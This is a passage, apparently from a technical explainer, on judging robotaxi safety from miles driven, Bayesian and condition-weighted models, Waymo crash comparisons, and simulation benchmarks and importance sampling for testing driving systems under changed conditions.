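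A simplified version with invented probabilities shows why. Before the test, the assessor considers three possibilities:

- **90%:** the car has reached its goal of 10⁻¹⁰, and its miles are independent.
- **9%:** the car is at the limit of 10⁻⁸, and its miles are independent.
- **1%:** the car is at the limit of 10⁻⁸, but its failures are so strongly correlated that once one mile goes well, all the others in the test do too. In practice, this could mean that the test roads were all easy or that nobody noticed the failures.

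| Accident-free miles | Confidence that the car has reached its goal |
|---|---|
| 0 | 90.0% |
| 300 million | 98.4% |
| 1 billion | 98.8% |
| 10 billion | 97.1% |
| 50 billion | 37.7% |

The first billion failure-free miles practically rule out the second possibility. They are no evidence against the third, because a car with perfectly correlated failures is as likely to complete a billion miles without failure as it is to complete one mile. Even the excellent car would be expected to have about five failures in 50 billion miles, so a clean record eventually becomes evidence against that possibility too.

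No robotaxi fleet has driven close to 50 billion miles. With these numbers, the assessor's confidence therefore has a practical limit just below 99%. The assessor can raise that limit only with other evidence, for example that the test included hard roads and that someone checked the logs for missed failures.

A few failures can make higher confidence in a car's safety possible. If the car has one isolated failure and then drives on normally, its failures cannot be perfectly correlated, so confidence can approach 100%. But each failure also greatly increases the number of miles required, and consecutive failures increase it further.

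Assuming independence does little harm if the assessor has good reason to think that clustering is very unlikely, but even a small doubt can matter a lot. In a general software example from Salako and Zhao, 100,000 failure-free tests support 99% confidence that the failure probability is at most 0.000047 per test, if the tests are independent. A 0.35% doubt about independence raises that limit to 0.1, about 2,000 times as high. The effect is much weaker for software that may contain no faults, but Salako and Zhao don't expect a driving system that relies on machine learning to be fault-free.

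### The same car on a different mix of roads

A change in conditions can raise the pfm even if the car drives exactly as before. Popov (2025), in *Why Black-Box Bayesian Safety Assessment of Autonomous Vehicles is Problematic*, divides the ODD into operating conditions, such as motorways in rain, and writes the overall pfm as a weighted sum:

pfm = share₁ × pfm₁ + share₂ × pfm₂ + … , with one term for each condition

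Suppose a car fails once per million miles on streets and 20 times per million on freeways. If freeways make up 5% of its miles, its overall rate is 0.95 × 1 + 0.05 × 20 = 1.95 failures per million miles. If that share rises to 30%, the rate rises to 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 20 = 6.7.

A tester who doesn't know the two rates is in a worse position. After 1.54 million accident-free miles, 5% of them on freeways, the 3/n rule gives an upper limit of 1.95 accidents per million miles for that mix. But only 77,000 of those miles were on freeways, too few to rule out a freeway rate of 39 per million. If the freeway share rises to 30%, freeway accidents alone could contribute 11.7 per million miles, six times the original limit, because the freeway share has grown sixfold. In general, the tester has to multiply the limit by the largest factor by which any condition's share has grown, and if a condition had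 no test miles, there is no limit.

Popov's example shows that accident-free driving can make the forecast worse. He assumes five operating conditions and gives each a prior estimate of its failure rate and its share of miles. Five cars then drive a total of 500 miles without an accident, with many of those miles in the worst condition.

| Condition | Failures per 1,000 miles, before → after | Share of miles, before → after |
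|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6.6 → 4.7 | 10% → 23% |
| 2 | 2.5 → 2.2 | 10% → 22% |
| 3 | 1.3 → 1.2 | 40% → 25% |
| 4 | 2.0 → 1.9 | 30% → 18% |
| 5 | 2.5 → 2.2 | 10% → 13% |

The estimated failure rate falls for every condition, but the weighted sum rises from 2.3 to 2.5 failures per 1,000 miles because the conditions' shares have changed. With the old shares, it would have fallen to 2.0. A model with a single overall pfm cannot account for this change. Under that model, confidence that the rate is below 2 per 1,000 miles rises from 41% to 56%, whereas under Popov's model it falls to 36%.

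Popov calls his examples contrived, and no company would deploy a car that fails every few hundred miles. The forecast gets worse only because he treats the 500 test miles as evidence about where the cars will drive later, which is reasonable if testing resembles normal service. If the developers sought out difficult roads, they should base the share of driving in each condition on their planned service and use the test miles only to estimate the failure rate in each condition. The cars' good record in condition 1 would then improve the forecast, as one would expect.

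Developers need separate records for each driving condition. With these records, they can forecast safety for a new mix of conditions and limit further testing to the conditions with too little evidence.

### What can carry over to a new city or new software?

Bayesian inference lets an assessor combine test miles with earlier evidence, such as simulations. The assessor starts with a prior, which assigns a probability to every possible value of the probability of failure per mile (pfm), and updates it with the test results. Choosing a complete prior usually requires assumptions that nobody can justify. In conservative Bayesian inference, the assessor instead states a few beliefs about the pfm and calculates the result from the least favourable prior that fits them.

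Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020) apply this to the 275 million miles in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*. Suppose the assessor is 90% confident, before road testing, that a car is 100 times as safe as a human driver. In the worst case, the remaining 10% probability is on a car exactly as safe as a human driver, the hardest kind of unacceptable car to detect. The odds start at 9 to 1, and 95% confidence requires 19 to 1. The car reaches those odds after 69 million accident-free miles. If the assessor starts with only 10% confidence, it needs 476 million.

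The reduction of about 200 million miles depends entirely on the 90% prior, so that figure needs evidence. Zhao and colleagues suggest basing it on a safety subsystem simple enough to verify by conventional methods, such as one that stops the car when the main software fails. A car without such a backup should not get the same prior as a car with one.

One example is a car that has driven 69 million miles without an accident in city A and is about to start driving in city B. The assessor must also judge how likely it is that the car's probability of failure per mile is no higher in B than in A. The same calculation applies when the software changes instead of the city.

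| Confidence that B is no worse than A | Further accident-free miles needed in B |
|---|---|
| 100% | 0 |
| 99% | about 19 million |
| 80% | about 170 million |

At 80%, city B needs more miles than city A did, because the assessor does not start with a separate 90% belief about B. At 10% or below, the method gives no confidence in B no matter how far the car drives. A longer accident-free record in A can eventually lower confidence in B, because it increasingly suggests that A is unusually easy.

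Accident-free miles from before a change count afterward only with evidence that the change made nothing worse, and 99% confidence in that is hard to establish. For example, the fine-tuned planners in *To Route or to Adapt?* drove worse than the original in all four test cities. Evidence for a new version might include closed-loop tests in every existing city. Evidence for a new city might include a comparison of its road types, weather and traffic with those of the old city.

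Popov points out that conservative inference also ignores the mix of conditions, because it still uses one overall pfm. In his example without accidents, it gave 54% confidence that the rate was below 2 per 1,000, compared with 36% from his own model. With two accidents in the 500 miles, its confidence fell to about 0.003%, while his model still gave 34%. The method is therefore cautious about the prior, but this doesn't protect against a model that leaves something out.

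### Waymo's record on city streets

Waymo's fleet has now driven far enough for direct comparisons with human drivers. Waymo reports that its cars drove 271.3 million miles without a human driver up to June 2026, with 82% fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had over the same distance and 95% fewer crashes causing serious injury or death. The published differences imply about 183 injury crashes where human drivers would have had 1,024, and about 3 serious crashes where they would have had 58.

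| Area | Miles (millions) | Waymo: injury crashes per million miles | Human drivers | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 92.1 | 0.56 | 1.95 | −71% |
| San Francisco | 82.4 | 0.67 | 6.71 | −90% |
| Los Angeles | 67.1 | 0.86 | 2.49 | −65% |
| Austin | 21.1 | 0.52 | 3.25 | −84% |
| Atlanta | 8.6 | 0.81 | 6.44 | −87% |

With only three serious crashes, the estimated reduction depends heavily on chance. If crashes are independent, the true reduction could be anywhere from about 85% to 99%, which is large even at the low end.

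The human rates come from police records and mileage estimates for passenger cars on surface streets in the same areas. Waymo adjusts them for where its cars drive within each city. In a hypothetical city, people drive 80% of their miles in quiet districts, with 2 injury crashes per million miles, and 20% downtown, with 6. The city average is 2.8. If robotaxis drive 70% of their miles downtown, the matched benchmark is 0.3 × 2 + 0.7 × 6 = 4.8. A robotaxi rate of 1.2 would be 57% below the city average but 75% below the matched benchmark. The adjustment uses the same weighted sum as Popov's, and it makes the comparison fairer if the model of how risk varies across the city is right.

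Waymo also adjusts the human injury-crash rate upward because an estimated 32% of injury crashes are not reported to the police. Without this adjustment, the overall human rate would fall from 3.77 to about 2.56 injury crashes per million miles, and Waymo's rate of 0.67 would still be 74% lower.

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research group funded by insurers, did its own analysis of Waymo's crashes from 2021 to 2024. Its *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* reports 64 crashes serious enough for a police report in about 50 million driverless miles. Smart Cities Dive gives the rates as 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers, which makes Waymo's rate 68% lower.

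The results by city are less uniform. According to Collision Repair Mag, the reduction was 76% in Phoenix and 71% in Los Angeles but only 35% in San Francisco, and in Austin Waymo's rate was 4% above the human one. The Austin figure means little, because it comes from about 555,000 miles, in which a driver with the overall human rate would have had about two crashes. San Francisco has the largest reduction in Waymo's injury data but a much smaller one in the IIHS data. IIHS covered earlier years and also counted crashes without injuries, so both can be right, but a single percentage for "safer than humans" depends on which crashes it includes.

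IIHS staff had to judge from the operators' written descriptions which crashes a person would have reported to the police. Jang (2026), in *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, had a language model make similar judgements and classed 26.8% of crashes as certainly or possibly reportable, compared with 21.6% for IIHS. If Waymo's count were too low by the same proportion, its rate would be about 1.6 per million miles, still 61% below the human rate.

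Jang also found that about half of driverless crashes involved a car with nobody inside to be hurt. This explains around 42% of the gap between driverless and human-driven cars in the share of crashes that cause injury, so it may make Waymo's injury results look somewhat better than they should. Empty cars probably have less effect on the number of crashes in which an airbag inflates in any vehicle, and Waymo had 82% fewer of those as well.

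### Pricing a city without any miles

An insurer may have to set a price for a new city before any robotaxi has driven there. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (Jang, 2026) tried to forecast risk in such cities from 648 Waymo crashes over an estimated 116 million miles between June 2025 and April 2026. Crash rates ranged from 2.90 per million miles in Phoenix to 10.15 in Austin, with an average of 5.59. These rates are higher than those from IIHS because they include contacts too minor to report to the police.

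Actuaries blend a city's own record with the average of all cities, and the weight they give the city's own record is called its credibility. Phoenix has a credibility of 0.46, so its estimate is 0.46 × 2.90 + 0.54 × 5.59, or about 4.4. Austin, with far fewer miles, has a credibility of only 0.12.

Some of the difference between cities may come from the mileage estimates. Jang allocated miles to each city according to its share of Waymo's total up to December 2025, which gives Austin 6.3%. But judging by Waymo's later figures, Austin accounted for about 11% of the miles in the first half of 2026. With the shares from those six months, Austin's rate would be about 5.7 and Phoenix's about 4.5.

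For a new city, the model gives more weight to existing cities with similar roads, population and human crash records. Boston, for instance, most resembles San Francisco.

| New city | Forecast crashes per million miles (median) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Denver | 0.98 | 0.20 to 3.94 |
| Boston | 1.18 | 0.14 to 8.28 |
| Miami | 0.68 | 0.05 to 11.3 |

These intervals are very wide, with Miami's upper end about 250 times its lower end. The medians also look too low, since all three are less than half the lowest rate in any existing city. This is probably because Jang's formula for a new city leaves out the effect of the software version. For the version involved in about 99% of the crashes, that effect multiplies the rate by roughly six. Including it would raise the medians to about 4 to 7 crashes per million miles, in line with the existing cities.

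Jang also tested the method by leaving out one city at a time and predicting its crashes from the other three. Models that allowed cities to differ predicted crashes far better than one that assumed the same rate everywhere. But weighting the cities by similarity was no better than treating them as interchangeable, and a simulation suggested that reliably detecting an advantage would take about twelve cities. So there is not yet good evidence that a safe record in San Francisco should count for more in Boston than in Denver.

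### Koopman's objections

In *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a message to a mailing list of safety engineers, Koopman (2025) lists reasons to distrust conclusions based on miles driven. Any software update or change in the environment can invalidate earlier experience. The human baseline varies widely, and companies have an incentive to pick a flattering one. A low overall accident rate can also hide situations in which the cars drive badly or shift risk onto other people.

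The objection about baselines is the easiest to answer for Waymo's injury crashes. The human rate would have to be overstated more than fivefold to explain the difference. Even the lowest human rate in the table, in Phoenix, is more than twice Waymo's highest. Waymo counts crashes regardless of fault and publishes a list of the reports it used, so others can check its selection. Eric Teoh, who led the IIHS study, told Claims Journal that it is fair to say Waymo's cars have "lower crash rates than humans in the areas they operate".

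Software updates are harder to dismiss. Waymo's rate has stayed low through years of updates, some evidence that a typical update does little harm. But a bad one could easily go unnoticed in the cumulative rate. If one version had three times the usual injury rate for 5 million miles, it would cause about seven extra injury crashes and raise the overall rate from 0.67 to 0.70 per million miles. Rates for each version would be more informative, but a new version has few miles at first, when developers most need to know its rate.

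Koopman's point about hidden situations also holds. The 11 entries into closed freeway lanes last autumn caused no collisions or injuries, so they would not affect Waymo's crash rates. Jonathan Adkins, head of the Governors Highway Safety Association, argues in Smart Cities Dive that people should judge the technology by data from millions of miles, not by one viral video or isolated incident. That is sound advice for comparing overall safety, but a few incidents can be better evidence of whether the cars can handle a closed lane than millions of uneventful miles.

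### Which claims survive?

The best-supported claim is that Waymo's past driving on surface streets, in the cities where it operates, has resulted in far fewer injury crashes per mile than human driving. Waymo's data and the IIHS study agree on the direction of the difference, and plausible corrections reduce it but don't eliminate it.

The evidence on deaths is weaker. Waymo's 271.3 million miles are close to the 275 million in Kalra and Paddock's calculation, but that calculation applies only if nobody died and the software and conditions stayed the same. Waymo's comparison combines deaths with serious injuries, and its miles come from several software versions and a changing mix of cities.

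A forecast for the same streets next year is reasonable if the developers have good evidence that their updates didn't make the cars less safe and the mix of driving changes little. That forecast doesn't extend to freeways, which the human benchmark leaves out. For a new city, past miles justify a cautious start and some optimism, but Jang's intervals are too wide to support a claim that the cars will be as safe there. Developers would need evidence from the new conditions, and they can get some of it before launch through targeted tests and reweighted simulation.

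## How can a driving system be tested under changed conditions?

Before launch, developers can test a system on data that differ from its training data in known ways, change one input at a time, and simulate rare events more often than they occur in real driving. The failures described in the earlier sections suggest varying the place, the date, the stored map, the route and what happens on the road.

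### What to hold out

A geographically disjoint split keeps the test streets out of training. Some claims need other data held out as well:

- **Dates:** train on drives up to a certain day and test on later drives along the same streets. Choosing test dates at random doesn't work, because training drives from after a repainting would already show the new lane lines.
- **Map versions:** keep the old maps, as Nuro did, and test recent drives with a version that played no part in training or tuning.
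- **Routes:** find junctions that the training drives only crossed straight on, and test left turns there, with commands from a real navigation program.
- **Incidents:** after a failure, use some of the recorded events for the repair and save others for the test, keeping all recordings of one lane closure together.

If a test changes several things at once, as the Boston-to-Singapore tests did, a low score doesn't show which change caused it. Changing one thing at a time separates the causes but can miss failures that occur only when changes are combined. A planner might handle an outdated map or a late command but not both, so a test that changes everything at once is also worth adding.

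### The same scene with a different map

In a paired test, the tester runs the same scene twice and changes only one input. Suppose a tester has 200 junctions whose layout has changed since an older map was made. A run counts as a pass if the car drives safely, whichever exit it takes. The car first drives each junction in simulation with a correct map and a correct, timely route, and passes 180. The tester then repeats all 200 with one input changed. The numbers in the table are invented.

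| Changed input | Passed | Newly failed | Newly passed | What the comparison isolates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 180 | – | – | – |
| Outdated map | 160 | 24 | 4 | Reliance on the old layout |
| Map shifted by 1 m | 170 | 14 | 4 | Sensitivity to localization errors |
| No map | 170 | 20 | 10 | What a correct map contributes |
| Late route command | 174 | 9 | 3 | Need for early notice of a turn |
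| Wrong route command | 150 | 32 | 2 | Willingness to follow an unsafe command |

The car passes ten more junctions with no map than with the outdated one, so the old map does more harm than good at these junctions. This doesn't justify removing the map everywhere, because every junction in this test has changed and most real ones have not. The car passes ten fewer junctions with no map than with a correct one, but the two middle columns show that the result changed at 30. The ten junctions that the car passes only without a correct map may point to a software fault.

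Pairing makes the comparison more precise, because a difficult junction is equally difficult in both runs. If b junctions newly fail and c newly pass out of n, the standard error of the net change is about

√(b + c − (b − c)²/n)

For the outdated map, the standard error is √(28 − 2), or 5.1, so the loss of 20 junctions has a 95% margin of about ±10. With two separate sets of 200 junctions, the margin would be ±14, and the tester would need almost twice as many junctions in each set to match the paired test. The loss of six junctions from the late command has a margin of about ±7, so it could be due to chance. These margins assume that the junctions are independent, so ten junctions from one resurfacing project would provide less evidence than ten unrelated ones. The tester should also repeat the unchanged runs with different random traffic to see how many results change because of traffic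 alone.

Researchers have run parts of this test. *D2HDMap* shifted and rotated a stored map by random amounts, with standard deviations of 2 m and 5°, on roads kept separate from the training data. Its network's score fell from 44.8 to 25.4 mAP. A version trained with such errors scored 32.3 with the shifted map and no lower than the original with an accurate one. A tester would still need the score without a map to know whether the shifted map is worth using. Monninger and colleagues included that comparison in their tests of incomplete maps.

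Another test is to remove the cameras and keep the map. *Driving on Memory* did this with the planner DrivoR, leaving it only ego status and an HD map. With no view of the current traffic, DrivoR scored 86.6 on the original NAVSIM benchmark, more than UniAD's 83.4 with cameras. On the newer NAVSIM v2, it scored 40.8.

### The same drive with different instructions

In *ICR-Drive*, Hamid, Cui and Liang (2026) ran paired route tests on two planners that take written instructions, LMDrive and BEVDriver. They kept the route, weather, traffic density and random seed the same in the CARLA simulator and changed only the wording of the instructions. For example, they replaced "Proceed ahead and make a left turn" with "Just up ahead, take a left" (reworded), "Make a turn up ahead" (vague), or an order to ignore the navigation and turn right (misleading). They wrote eight versions of each kind for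 every route. The table shows the average driving scores.

| Instruction | LMDrive, short routes | BEVDriver, short routes | LMDrive, long routes | BEVDriver, long routes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 70.4 | 70.2 | 35.6 | 48.9 |
| Reworded | 55.5 | 61.2 | 40.8 | 43.3 |
| Typing errors, odd capitals | 56.0 | 69.7 | 45.1 | 42.8 |
| Vague | 55.2 | 60.4 | 28.5 | 31.3 |
| Misleading | 36.8 | 37.7 | 31.2 | 34.7 |

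Vague and misleading instructions lowered the score in every case. The effect of typing errors is less clear. They apparently raised LMDrive's score on long routes by 9.4 points when the faulty instructions came from templates, but the score fell by 5.0 points when Hamid and colleagues had a language model write them. Fixing the random seed removes one source of chance, but the result still depends on the exact words and routes. A tester therefore needs many versions of each change and should report how much the results vary.

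Safety scores can also improve because a car completes less of its route and so has less time to break rules. With vague instructions on long routes, BEVDriver's infraction score rose from 0.82 to 0.95 (1 means no violations), while its route completion fell from 60% to 32%.

The test described earlier, in which Wu and colleagues gave planners every feasible command at a junction, is also a paired test. Their measure combines safety and obedience by giving a plan its PDM score if it ends on the commanded route and zero otherwise. After training on the additional commands, a planner called SSR followed 70.2% of them instead of 62.8%, but its combined score fell from 49.9 to 48.6 because it drove less safely. This measure suits commands that the car should follow, but it would also reward obeying a command to enter a closed road. Tests of wrong routes therefore need a separate score for safety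 alone.

### Editing recorded scenes

Some hazards are so rare that even a large set of held-out recordings contains few of them. In *Can Vehicle Motion Planning Generalize to Realistic Long-tail Scenarios?*, Hallgarten, Zapata and colleagues (2024) first searched for hard cases in Val14, the nuPlan test set. They found 51 scenes in which PDM-Closed, the rule-based planner from an earlier section, scored below 60. Of these, 28 were due to simulation errors, such as the car starting too close to an obstacle or another simulated car running a red light. Another 13 were basic failures such as getting stuck at a stop line.

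The interPlan benchmark tests driving systems on 80 edited versions of ordinary nuPlan scenes, ten for each of eight types. The edits add traffic cones, parked or crashed cars, and pedestrians who step out as the test car approaches. In 30 scenes, the destination is changed so that the car has to change lanes in light, medium or heavy traffic. A system scores zero if it collides or gets stuck behind the obstacle.

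PDM-Closed was the best of the standard planners, but its score fell from 92 on Val14 to 42 on interPlan.

| Type of scene | PDM-Closed score |
|---|---|
| Steering around a parked car | 74 |
| Changing lanes (three types) | 62 each |
| Pedestrians crossing unexpectedly | 48 |
| Construction zone | 18 |
| Overtaking through the oncoming lane | 9 |
| Accident site | 0 |

Even PDM-Closed's average score of 42 overstates its performance. It cannot change lanes and never reached the required lane in the scenes that required a lane change, but it still scored 62 in them for driving safely and comfortably. Counting those scenes as failures would lower its average to about 19. The scores for individual scene types are rough, however, because one scene is worth up to ten points.

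Later planners have done better. *Mosaic* (Le Large, Steiner and colleagues, 2026) collected the results in the table in April 2026. Both sets of results come from tests with reactive traffic.

| Planner | Val14 | interPlan |
|---|---|---|
| Recorded human drive | 80.3 | 14.8 |
| Diffusion Planner (learned) | 82.4 | 24.7 |
| IDM (rules) | 77.3 | 31.2 |
| FlowDrive (learned) | 85.4 | 37.0 |
| PDM-Closed (rules) | 92.1 | 41.2 |
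| FlowDrive* (learned, with rules) | 93.0 | 44.1 |
| Mosaic | 94.2 | 54.1 |

Mosaic takes one plan from FlowDrive* and one from PDM-Closed, rejects any that it predicts will cause a collision within 2 seconds, and follows the better remaining plan. *ExecDiffuser* (2026), a learned planner from October, reached 38.4. Some of PDM-Closed's original drop seems to come from a limit on how far it can move from the centre of its lane. *AGENTS-LLM* (2025) reports that a version allowed to move further scored 51.9 on interPlan and 90.8 on Val14.

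The human driver never saw the added obstacles, so the recorded path may run straight into them, and its score of 14.8 isn't evidence of bad driving. An edited scene therefore has no recorded human response to compare against, and a planner's result depends on the scoring rules and the simulated traffic. *nuPlan-R* (2025) found that rule-based planners lost points on nuPlan scenes when the other vehicles behaved more realistically. Hallgarten and colleagues address part of this uncertainty by using both cautious and assertive drivers in the lane-change scenes. An edited scene must also be solvable. *World Models as Adversaries* (2026) added a set of scenes, InterPlan-LongTail, that focuses on hazards from which a planner can still recover.

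### Roadworks from dashcam videos

Edited closures may differ from real ones. *Dash2Sim* (Ghosh, Pittaluga and colleagues, 2026) reconstructed 4,244 scenes from dashcam videos of roadworks in 17 US cities. The researchers worked out the car's path by matching the video with Google Street View images, then placed the cones, barrels and vehicles in 3D.

To find faulty reconstructions, one study simulated the human driver's recorded drive on an OpenStreetMap map. The driver had completed it without an incident, so a poor score would probably mean a mistake in the reconstruction or the map. The study kept the 2,201 scenes in which the human drive scored above 90. When planners drove these scenes in traffic that reacted to them, PDM-Closed scored 53.7 and the best planner, a version of Pluto that combines learning with rules, scored 59.7. Diffusion Planner scored 31.3 and collided in 39% of scenes.

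Much of the difficulty came from mapped lanes that were not in use. Ghosh and colleagues counted only the lanes on the human's route as drivable. With replayed traffic, PDM-Closed left this drivable area in 27.3% of scenes, compared with 9.4% when they counted every mapped lane as drivable. So in about 18% of scenes, its only drivable-area violation was entering a mapped lane that the human had not used. Some of those lanes may have been open, but entering a closed lane is the kind of mistake for which Waymo recalled its cars.

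The check against the map may have removed some of the most useful scenes. If workers had sent traffic over ground that the map doesn't show as road, even the human's drive would have scored badly and the scene would have been removed.

### Rendering a view that no camera recorded

interPlan and the dashcam scenes give planners the true positions of objects. Testing whether a system notices the cones in the first place requires images, including images from places where the recording car never was.

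3D Gaussian splatting is a common way to render a recorded street from new camera positions. A program represents the street as a very large number of small, coloured, partly transparent blobs, with separate groups for moving vehicles. It adjusts the blobs until the view from each recorded camera position matches the recorded image. It can then render the view from, for example, half a metre to the left. *FlowSim* (Wu, Marcos-Ramiro and colleagues, 2026) points out that the program relies on guesswork when the car goes somewhere the recording doesn't cover. For example, the side of a parked van that faced away from the camera has no recorded colour or shape.

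A learned world model is a network trained on many drives to predict the next images from the previous images, the map and the positions of road users. It can continue a scene in directions nobody drove, but it then relies on its own earlier predictions, so its errors can build up much as a planner's do.

Cao, Hallgarten and colleagues (2025), in *Pseudo-Simulation for Autonomous Driving*, avoid rendering during the test. Their method, the basis of NAVSIM v2, approximates a closed-loop test in two stages:

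1. The planner receives a real recorded frame and plans 4 seconds ahead. A simulator carries out the plan among reactive vehicles, which gives a score s₁ and the place where the car ends up.
2. Before any planner takes the test, a program has rendered views from around the place the human driver reached, up to 2 m to either side and at various distances along the road. The planner plans another 4 seconds from each view.
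3. Each of these second plans gets a score. Its weight is exp(−d²/0.2), where d is the distance between the view's starting point and the place where the first plan ended. The weighted average is s₂.
4. The final score is s₁ × s₂.

Suppose the first plan scores 0.8 and ends 0.1 m from one view and 0.4 m from another. With distances in metres, the weights are 0.95 and 0.45, or 68% and 32% of the total weight. If the planner scores 0.9 from the nearer view and 0.4 from the farther one, the weighted average s₂ is 0.74 and the final score is 0.8 × 0.74 = 0.59. A planner that drifts left is therefore tested mostly on views from the left, where it has to recover.

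This takes about 13 plans per scene instead of the 80 in an 8-second nuPlan simulation. But the planner can correct itself only once, so the test can miss slower drift. Cao and colleagues also removed starting points where the car would already be off the road or in a collision.

### Do simulated results match real ones?

Cao and colleagues compared pseudo-simulation scores with nuPlan's closed-loop scores for 83 planners. Pseudo-simulation explained 80% of the variation in the closed-loop scores (R² = 0.8), compared with 70% for the best open-loop method. However, the 83 planners are variants of only five designs, so they provide less evidence than 83 independent planners would. They also received true object positions, so this comparison does not test the rendered images.

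A second experiment tested the images with a camera-based planner. The planner scored 62.3 on real frames and 61.0 on rendered frames from the same positions, so rendering had little effect on the score. It scored 44.2 on rendered frames from the second stage. Its accuracy at labelling the road and vehicles was almost the same on both sets of rendered frames (37.6 and 36.9), which suggests that the unfamiliar positions, rather than poor image quality, lowered the score.

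NAVSIM v2 also distinguishes planners that sense their surroundings from those that don't. On its leaderboard in March 2026, a network given only ego status scored 14.1, while DrivoR, which uses cameras, scored 54.5.

These studies all compare one simulation with another or with recorded images. Cao and colleagues say they have not shown that their scores predict performance on real roads. *Cam2Sim* (2026) compares a real drive with two simulated versions, one rendered with ordinary computer graphics and one with Gaussian splatting, but the drive covers only one 450 m residential street in Munich.

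FlowSim, a newer approach, predicts the internal features that a particular driving system would have computed from its cameras and passes them directly to that system's later stages, without producing images. Each step takes 0.04–0.06 seconds. To check this method, Wu and colleagues gave the same system real and simulated inputs for the same moment and compared its plans. They report that the plans matched as well as they do with image-based simulators, and often better.

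That check is useful for any simulator, but it requires a real recording, and a tester mainly needs the simulator for places where no recording exists. FlowSim learns the features of one version of a driving system, so an update to perception would require a new simulator. It also uses a map to predict those features. If the tester gave it the outdated map, the simulated road would match the map's error. The simulator therefore needs the true layout even when the planner gets the old map.

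### Counting rare crashes

A simulator that reproduces real traffic faithfully also reproduces its long uneventful stretches. Importance sampling shortens the test by making dangerous scenes more common and then correcting for this in the result. Each simulated crash gets a weight:

weight = real frequency of the scene / frequency in the test

The estimated crash rate is the sum of the weights of all runs that ended in a crash, divided by the number of runs.

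Suppose a car runs a red light in front of the ego vehicle in 1 in 100,000 real drives. A tester includes this scene in 100 of 1,000 runs, and 20 of those 100 end in a crash. Each crash is weighted by the scene's real frequency divided by its test frequency, which is 0.00001 / 0.1 = 0.0001. The scene therefore contributes 20 × 0.0001 / 1,000 = 0.000002 crashes per drive. Without importance sampling, the tester would need about 10 million runs to see 20 such crashes.

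If the scene becomes ten times as common, its contribution also rises tenfold, to 0.00002. The tester can calculate this from the old runs, provided the scene is unchanged. The tester cannot read interPlan scores this way, because each of the benchmark's eight types makes up an eighth of it, however rare that type is on the road.

### The Driving Intelligence Test

*Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, October 2026) describes a test for whole trips that uses importance sampling. At each moment, a program multiplies the natural probability of each action a nearby vehicle might take by the chance that the action would cause a crash. It adds up the results for each vehicle and picks the one with the highest total. It then makes that vehicle's dangerous actions more likely and leaves the other vehicles' behavior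 unchanged. The weight of a run is the product of the ratios of natural to test probabilities over the run.

The natural probabilities come from a traffic model based on recorded driving. Simulated drivers sometimes overlook one of their six nearest neighbours, and Liu and colleagues adjust how often this happens until the mix of crashes resembles real crash statistics.

In a companion paper, *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) report testing Autoware.Universe, an open-source driving system, for about 3,500 laps of a simulated urban test track. It crashed an estimated 3.01 times per 1,000 miles, about 1,000 times the human rate of 3 per million miles. *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles* had already described these laps in May 2025. Autoware.Universe is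 a research platform, so the result is weak evidence about commercial robotaxis.

The test revealed failures that nobody had planned for. In a small roundabout, the car sometimes got stuck when another vehicle edged into its path. The developers fixed the problem after Liu and colleagues reported it. In another case, the car stopped in the middle of a junction for a car that was facing a red light, because its prediction did not account for traffic lights.

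Liu and colleagues also tested 14 basic skills, of which the system passed six. It never hit a pedestrian on a crosswalk, but it hit a pedestrian crossing elsewhere in 79% of runs. They had bypassed perception by giving the system every object's true position, so the collisions came from prediction or planning. The crash rate therefore leaves out crashes that would have happened because the sensors missed something.

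Simulated human drivers crashed 2.93 times per million miles, close to the real rate of 3.00. Liu and colleagues had tuned the traffic model to crash statistics, so the match mainly shows that the tuning worked. They also drove a real car on the track among simulated vehicles and saw similar kinds of crashes, but didn't estimate a crash rate from those laps.

### When the real frequencies are unknown

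Calculating the weights requires the deployment distribution, which the tester no longer knows after a shift. Frequencies from older data may be a poor guide to it. *Integrated Scenario-based Analysis* (Ali, Sullivan and colleagues, 2024) combined ten years of US crash records with 34 million miles of recorded driving to estimate how often particular scenes occur. Turns at intersections accounted for 27.3% of vehicles in non-fatal crashes reported to the police, 13.3% of those in fatal crashes and 12.7% of near-crashes in the recorded driving. So even for a common manoeuvre, the share depends on which events the tester counts. The recordings also date from 2010 to 2013 and come from volunteers driving their own cars, who may take very different routes from a robotaxi.

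If a scene's future frequency is unknown, a tester can calculate how common the scene could become before it causes too many crashes. If the red-light scene above may contribute at most 0.00001 crashes per drive, it can become five times as common before it exceeds that limit. The tester then has to judge whether a fivefold increase is plausible, which is easier than estimating the exact frequency.

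Reweighting also makes estimates from old tests less precise. Suppose 50 of 1,000 runs contain roadworks, and the car will be deployed in a district where half of all drives do. Each run with roadworks then gets a weight of 10, and each of the others gets about 0.53. The usual formula for the effective sample size, the squared sum of the weights divided by the sum of their squares, gives about 190. The 1,000 runs are therefore about as informative as 190 runs from the new district, and most of the uncertainty comes from the 50 with roadworks.

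The Driving Intelligence Test can also miss some failures because it identifies dangerous moments using a model of human driving in place of the tested system. If the system fails in a situation that a human would handle, the test doesn't make that situation more common, so the failure may take very many laps to appear.

Weighting cannot correct for a scene that was never in the test. If the simulated traffic includes no police officer who signals the car to stop and then disappears behind a lorry, the test has no crashes from that scene to weight, and the scene adds zero to the estimate.

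## How is a change in conditions noticed after release?

No test includes every scene, so a released car will encounter conditions that its tests did not cover. It has to detect some of them within seconds, such as a lane closed that morning. Slower changes, such as a city replacing its traffic lights with roundabouts, are easier to detect in data from the whole fleet.

### Checking the limits of the ODD

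The simplest monitor compares current conditions with the written limits of the ODD. It might check that the car is inside the approved area and that the rain is not too heavy. The car needs a reliable measurement for each limit. Hodge and colleagues mention a mix-up between Celsius and Fahrenheit as a possible fault, which could make the monitor treat 30 °F, just below freezing, as a warm 30 °C.

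Written limits also do not cover what the system has learned, so they cannot reveal a traffic sign that belongs to the ODD but that the network never learned. Other monitors therefore try to detect conditions that are unfamiliar to the system.

### Comparing the sensors with the stored map

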